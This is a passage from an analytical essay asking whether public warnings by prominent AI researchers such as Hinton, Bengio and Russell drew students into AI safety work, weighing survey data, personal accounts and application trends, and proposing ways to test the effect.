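| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

Hinton, Bengio and Russell aren't in the table. The least common influences listed had five mentions each, so each of the three probably had fewer.

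Coefficient Giving's survey can't show that the academics' warnings had no effect, because it mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, before Hinton and Bengio had spoken out. Coefficient Giving also found some respondents through programs it funds, and people may have been more likely to mention those programs because their funder was asking. Russell's absence from the results is more informative, because he had been warning about advanced AI since 2013.

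Academics appear in the table, but for writing books rather than signing statements. MacAskill, Singer, Bostrom and Ord, all philosophers who held university posts, have 55 mentions in total. If no respondent named more than one of them, that is 17% of respondents. Some of their writing is about ethics or charity and led people to AI only later. Books also present hours of argument, so their influence is a poor guide to the influence of a one-sentence statement.

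The personal accounts published with the survey fit the same pattern:

- Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the safety organization Apollo Research, was handed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He then studied machine learning to prepare for safety work.
- Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, received Ord's book *The Precipice* as a new student at Harvard. Wu gives much of the credit to members of the student group, who kept nudging him to apply for things.
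- Neel Nanda came across the subject at 14 through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a piece of fan fiction by Yudkowsky. He nearly took a job in finance before trying three safety internships.
- Adam Kaufman, of Redwood Research, already thought superintelligence would be frightening but didn't expect it in his lifetime. He doubts he would have seriously considered the work without the friends he made in Harvard's group.

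None of the four mentions a warning from Hinton or Bengio. All of them got involved before either had issued one, and a Coefficient Giving staff member chose them partly to show that its kind of funding works. Their accounts still help explain the third step. Wu and Kaufman had heard the argument and taken it seriously, and they say they next needed other people.

*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is a later account of the same gap between believing and acting, by someone who read Yudkowsky's arguments in 2022, found them intellectually convincing and didn't do much about it. The Hugging Face break-in of 2026 finally made the danger feel real to them. Someone like this might truthfully tell a survey that an expert had convinced them, even though it took an incident to make them act.

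Before applications for its summer 2023 program closed, MATS reported that it had not yet seen a massive influx of applicants from its Twitter post or a mention on Rob Miles's channels. It had expected both to bring in weaker applicants on average. This evidence concerns advertising, not professors' warnings, but it suggests that reaching a large audience doesn't lead many people to complete a difficult application.

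A public figure can evidently produce a burst of responses to a short form. According to a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, an organizer of a 2021 survey by the nonprofit AI Safety Support estimated from the timing of the replies that about half the respondents came from Miles's audience. A warning from Hinton might similarly have increased interest in mailing lists and introductory courses while leaving fellowship applications almost unchanged.

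### Following a teacher

Academics also attract students by being good to learn from. One student in Harvard's first AI safety course chose it because the professor, Boaz Barak, was an expert from industry with "refreshing takes" on the subject. That student already helped run the university's safety group, so Barak influenced which course they took but didn't bring them into the field. Two classmates, writing at the same time, gave other reasons. One had read a popular book about alignment, and the other was impressed by AI's progress on competition mathematics.

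A survey that asked only whether "a professor" had influenced someone would not distinguish Barak's student from a person who changed careers after reading about Hinton. The difference matters because a teacher can attract students to any subject. David Krueger, now a machine learning professor in Montreal, discovered deep learning through Hinton's online lectures in 2012. He told Canada's parliament that he concluded it might produce superintelligent AI within decades, then went to study under Bengio. Hinton and Bengio, two of the most famous names in the diversion claim, therefore drew him into machine learning, but he was worried about extinction roughly a decade before either of them publicly warned of it.

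### Students who were ahead of their professors

Krueger also recalls that students took alignment seriously before their professors did. Before it became an accepted research topic, students wanted to work on it but their professors called it a waste of time. He had that conversation about half a dozen times at every AI conference he attended. He had seen the same thing in the early days of deep learning.

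According to Krueger, interest in alignment surged from 2020, mostly because researchers needed its methods to make language models useful. From 2021, and more strongly in 2022, established researchers began to approach him because they now thought AI might really cause human extinction and wanted to know what to do. Both changes came before Hinton left Google.

Krueger's memories of conferences are weak evidence, because they come from one person who would naturally have met the students keenest on alignment. But a survey from the summer of 2022 partly supports him. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that, among the wide range of machine learning researchers surveyed, those with five years' experience or less thought advanced AI was riskier than their seniors did. Gates's interviews showed no clear difference by age, so the pattern isn't certain.

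MATS applications had also risen nearly fivefold by the summer 2023 round, so some of the growth came too early for the best-known warnings to have caused it. The March pause letter could have contributed, but so could ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Students and professors may have been reacting to the same progress in AI, but Krueger thinks the Statement still made a difference. He calls 2023 a "watershed moment" and credits the Statement with catalyzing the growing interest, respect and concern among AI researchers. He came up with the idea for it, so he has an obvious reason to think it mattered. His claim is also about researchers, and applying it to students would require a further inference.

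Russell's experience suggests that a prominent academic's warning can fail when other researchers in the field dismiss it. He began speaking out in 2013, and in April 2014 he published an article on the dangers of advanced AI with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark. Krueger now thinks this should have been a turning point, because Russell had co-written the main AI textbook and was a central figure in the field. At the time, it gave Krueger some hope, but he already expected an uphill battle. Many deep learning researchers dismissed Russell, associating him with older approaches to AI that they believed their own work was replacing. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all played down the risk at the time.

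The 2023 warnings from Hinton and Bengio could be expected to draw in more students than Russell's had, because the two had built the methods students were learning and had publicly changed their minds, even though this cast doubt on their life's work. A student who had dismissed Russell couldn't dismiss them on the same grounds. It is not known whether many students reasoned this way.

### Permission, supervisors and courses

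A warning can also bring in students who already believe it. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was partly an attempt to do this. Its introduction explains that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the Statement is meant to overcome this obstacle and make it common knowledge that many experts share those concerns. Common knowledge matters because a PhD student and their supervisor may both be worried, but neither will bring it up if each thinks the other would laugh.

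Krueger told the Canadian parliament that extinction had been a taboo subject for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared discussing it would hurt their careers. In 2020 and 2022, people also advised PhD applicants to say little about catastrophic risk.

The four steps leave out this route because the student's beliefs never change. Yet it may have diverted more students than persuasion did. The students Krueger met at conferences were already in machine learning, and a professor had told them to stick to it. If the Statement made that professor relent, it diverted a student who would otherwise have stayed in mainstream machine learning.

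Other indirect effects would take longer. A professor who became worried in 2023 might take on a first safety student in 2024 and teach a safety course the year after. Bengio changed research direction in 2023 and launched LawZero two years later, and a new research organization can hire and train people who never read the warnings. The big rise in MATS applications in the summer 2024 round, about a year after the Statement, is consistent with this kind of delay, but equally consistent with chatbots improving and student groups and fellowships becoming more numerous over that year.

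Student demand may have come before the courses. In the spring 2024 survey, more than half of Harvard undergraduates wanted more classes on the future impact of AI, and 20% said AI had already influenced which courses they chose. Harvard's first safety course began a year and a half later.

The statements may also have helped increase funding by convincing governments and donors that concern about the risk was respectable. 80,000 Hours, however, explains the field's growth without relying on the influence of famous professors. It partly credits the rise of advanced language models, and doubts that AI safety would have grown nearly as much without organizations actively recruiting people. 80,000 Hours is one of those organizations, so it isn't neutral.

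### Students whom skeptics may have kept away

Andrew Ng replied to the Statement within about a week, in a letter titled *Existential Risk?* on his education company's website. He wrote that the signers included AI scientists he really respected, but that he didn't get it. Millions of people have learned machine learning from Ng's online courses. A beginner who trusted him could reasonably have concluded that people worried about extinction were confused.

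Programs have no record of students whom the skeptics dissuaded from applying, so counts of applicants can show only the combined effect of the warnings and the skeptics' replies. If the warnings brought in 300 people and the replies kept 200 away, applications would rise by 100, and the warnings would look a third as persuasive as they were.

Skeptics could also have had no effect on students' choices, or the opposite of the effect they intended. A public quarrel between Turing Award winners is more interesting than a statement everyone accepts, and each of LeCun's dismissals gave newspapers another reason to explain what Hinton had said.

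Surveys of experts don't suggest that one side had won the argument. Of the people Field surveyed, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so some must have agreed with both. A student who asked around a typical department would probably have heard both views, which would not have done much to discourage them from working on safety.

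### Tests that could settle it

The easiest test would compare sign-ups in the weeks before and after each warning. Fellowships open applications too rarely for this, only two or three times a year. Introductory courses, mailing lists and career advice services take sign-ups all year, and most should still have the date of every form from 2023. If the warnings drew people in, sign-ups should have jumped in the days after 1 May, when Hinton left Google, and again after 30 May. A jump in mid-March would be harder to interpret, because GPT-4 came out only about a week before the pause letter.

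Another date to check is October 2024, when Hinton won the Nobel Prize. The prize put his warnings back in the news, and its timing had nothing to do with progress in AI. If sign-ups didn't rise that week, that would count against the idea that Hinton's fame draws people in. But a rise would show only that the news brought people to a web page. To find out whether it drew them into research, the organizations would have to check whether those people later applied for research programs, and compare them with people who signed up in an ordinary week.

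A slower test would use MATS and SPAR's information on where their applicants studied to check whether applications grew faster after 2023 at Toronto, Montreal and Berkeley, the universities of Hinton, Bengio and Russell, than at similar departments elsewhere. Everyone could read the warnings online, so this would measure only the extra effect of being near these academics, through talks, gossip and supervision. The warnings could therefore have drawn students in even if applications grew at the same rate in both groups.

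A study of this effect would also need to compare many universities. New York University, where LeCun teaches, is on the Seeding Initiative's list of places that need an AI safety group, but so are 35 other schools, so its listing is weak evidence of a skeptic's influence. Stanford, where Ng teaches, has a safety course and was the first home of MATS.

An experiment would give the clearest answer about the effect of endorsements. A program could email students an invitation to apply and randomly vary one sentence about the Statement on AI Risk. The sentence would name no signatories, name Hinton and Bengio, name the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, or name Hinton and Bengio but add that LeCun and Ng disagreed. The program would compare completed applications across the versions rather than rely on students' accounts of their own motives.

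Such an experiment needs a long mailing list. If 4% of students applied after the version with no names and 6% after the one naming Hinton and Bengio, the program would need about 1,900 students per version, or roughly 7,500 for all four, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An organization the size of Kairos, which got 6,000 applications in one round, could feasibly run it. But the result would apply to students in 2026 or 2027, most of whom have known Hinton's views for years. A weak effect now wouldn't prove that the effect was weak in 2023, when the news was fresh.

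Programs can only ask the people who applied in the meantime what drew them in. An open question should come first, because a list that includes Hinton will remind people of him. The form should then ask in which month the applicant first considered working on AI safety, and whether they had studied with any academic who influenced them or knew that person only from the news. Anyone who says they got interested in 2021 because of the Statement has misremembered something, and the share of such answers would show how far to trust the rest. The people choosing fellows shouldn't see the answers.

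To find students whom the skeptics kept away, researchers would have to survey people who never applied. A university could ask everyone finishing a machine learning course whether they had considered AI safety, what had put them off, and whose opinion they had believed.
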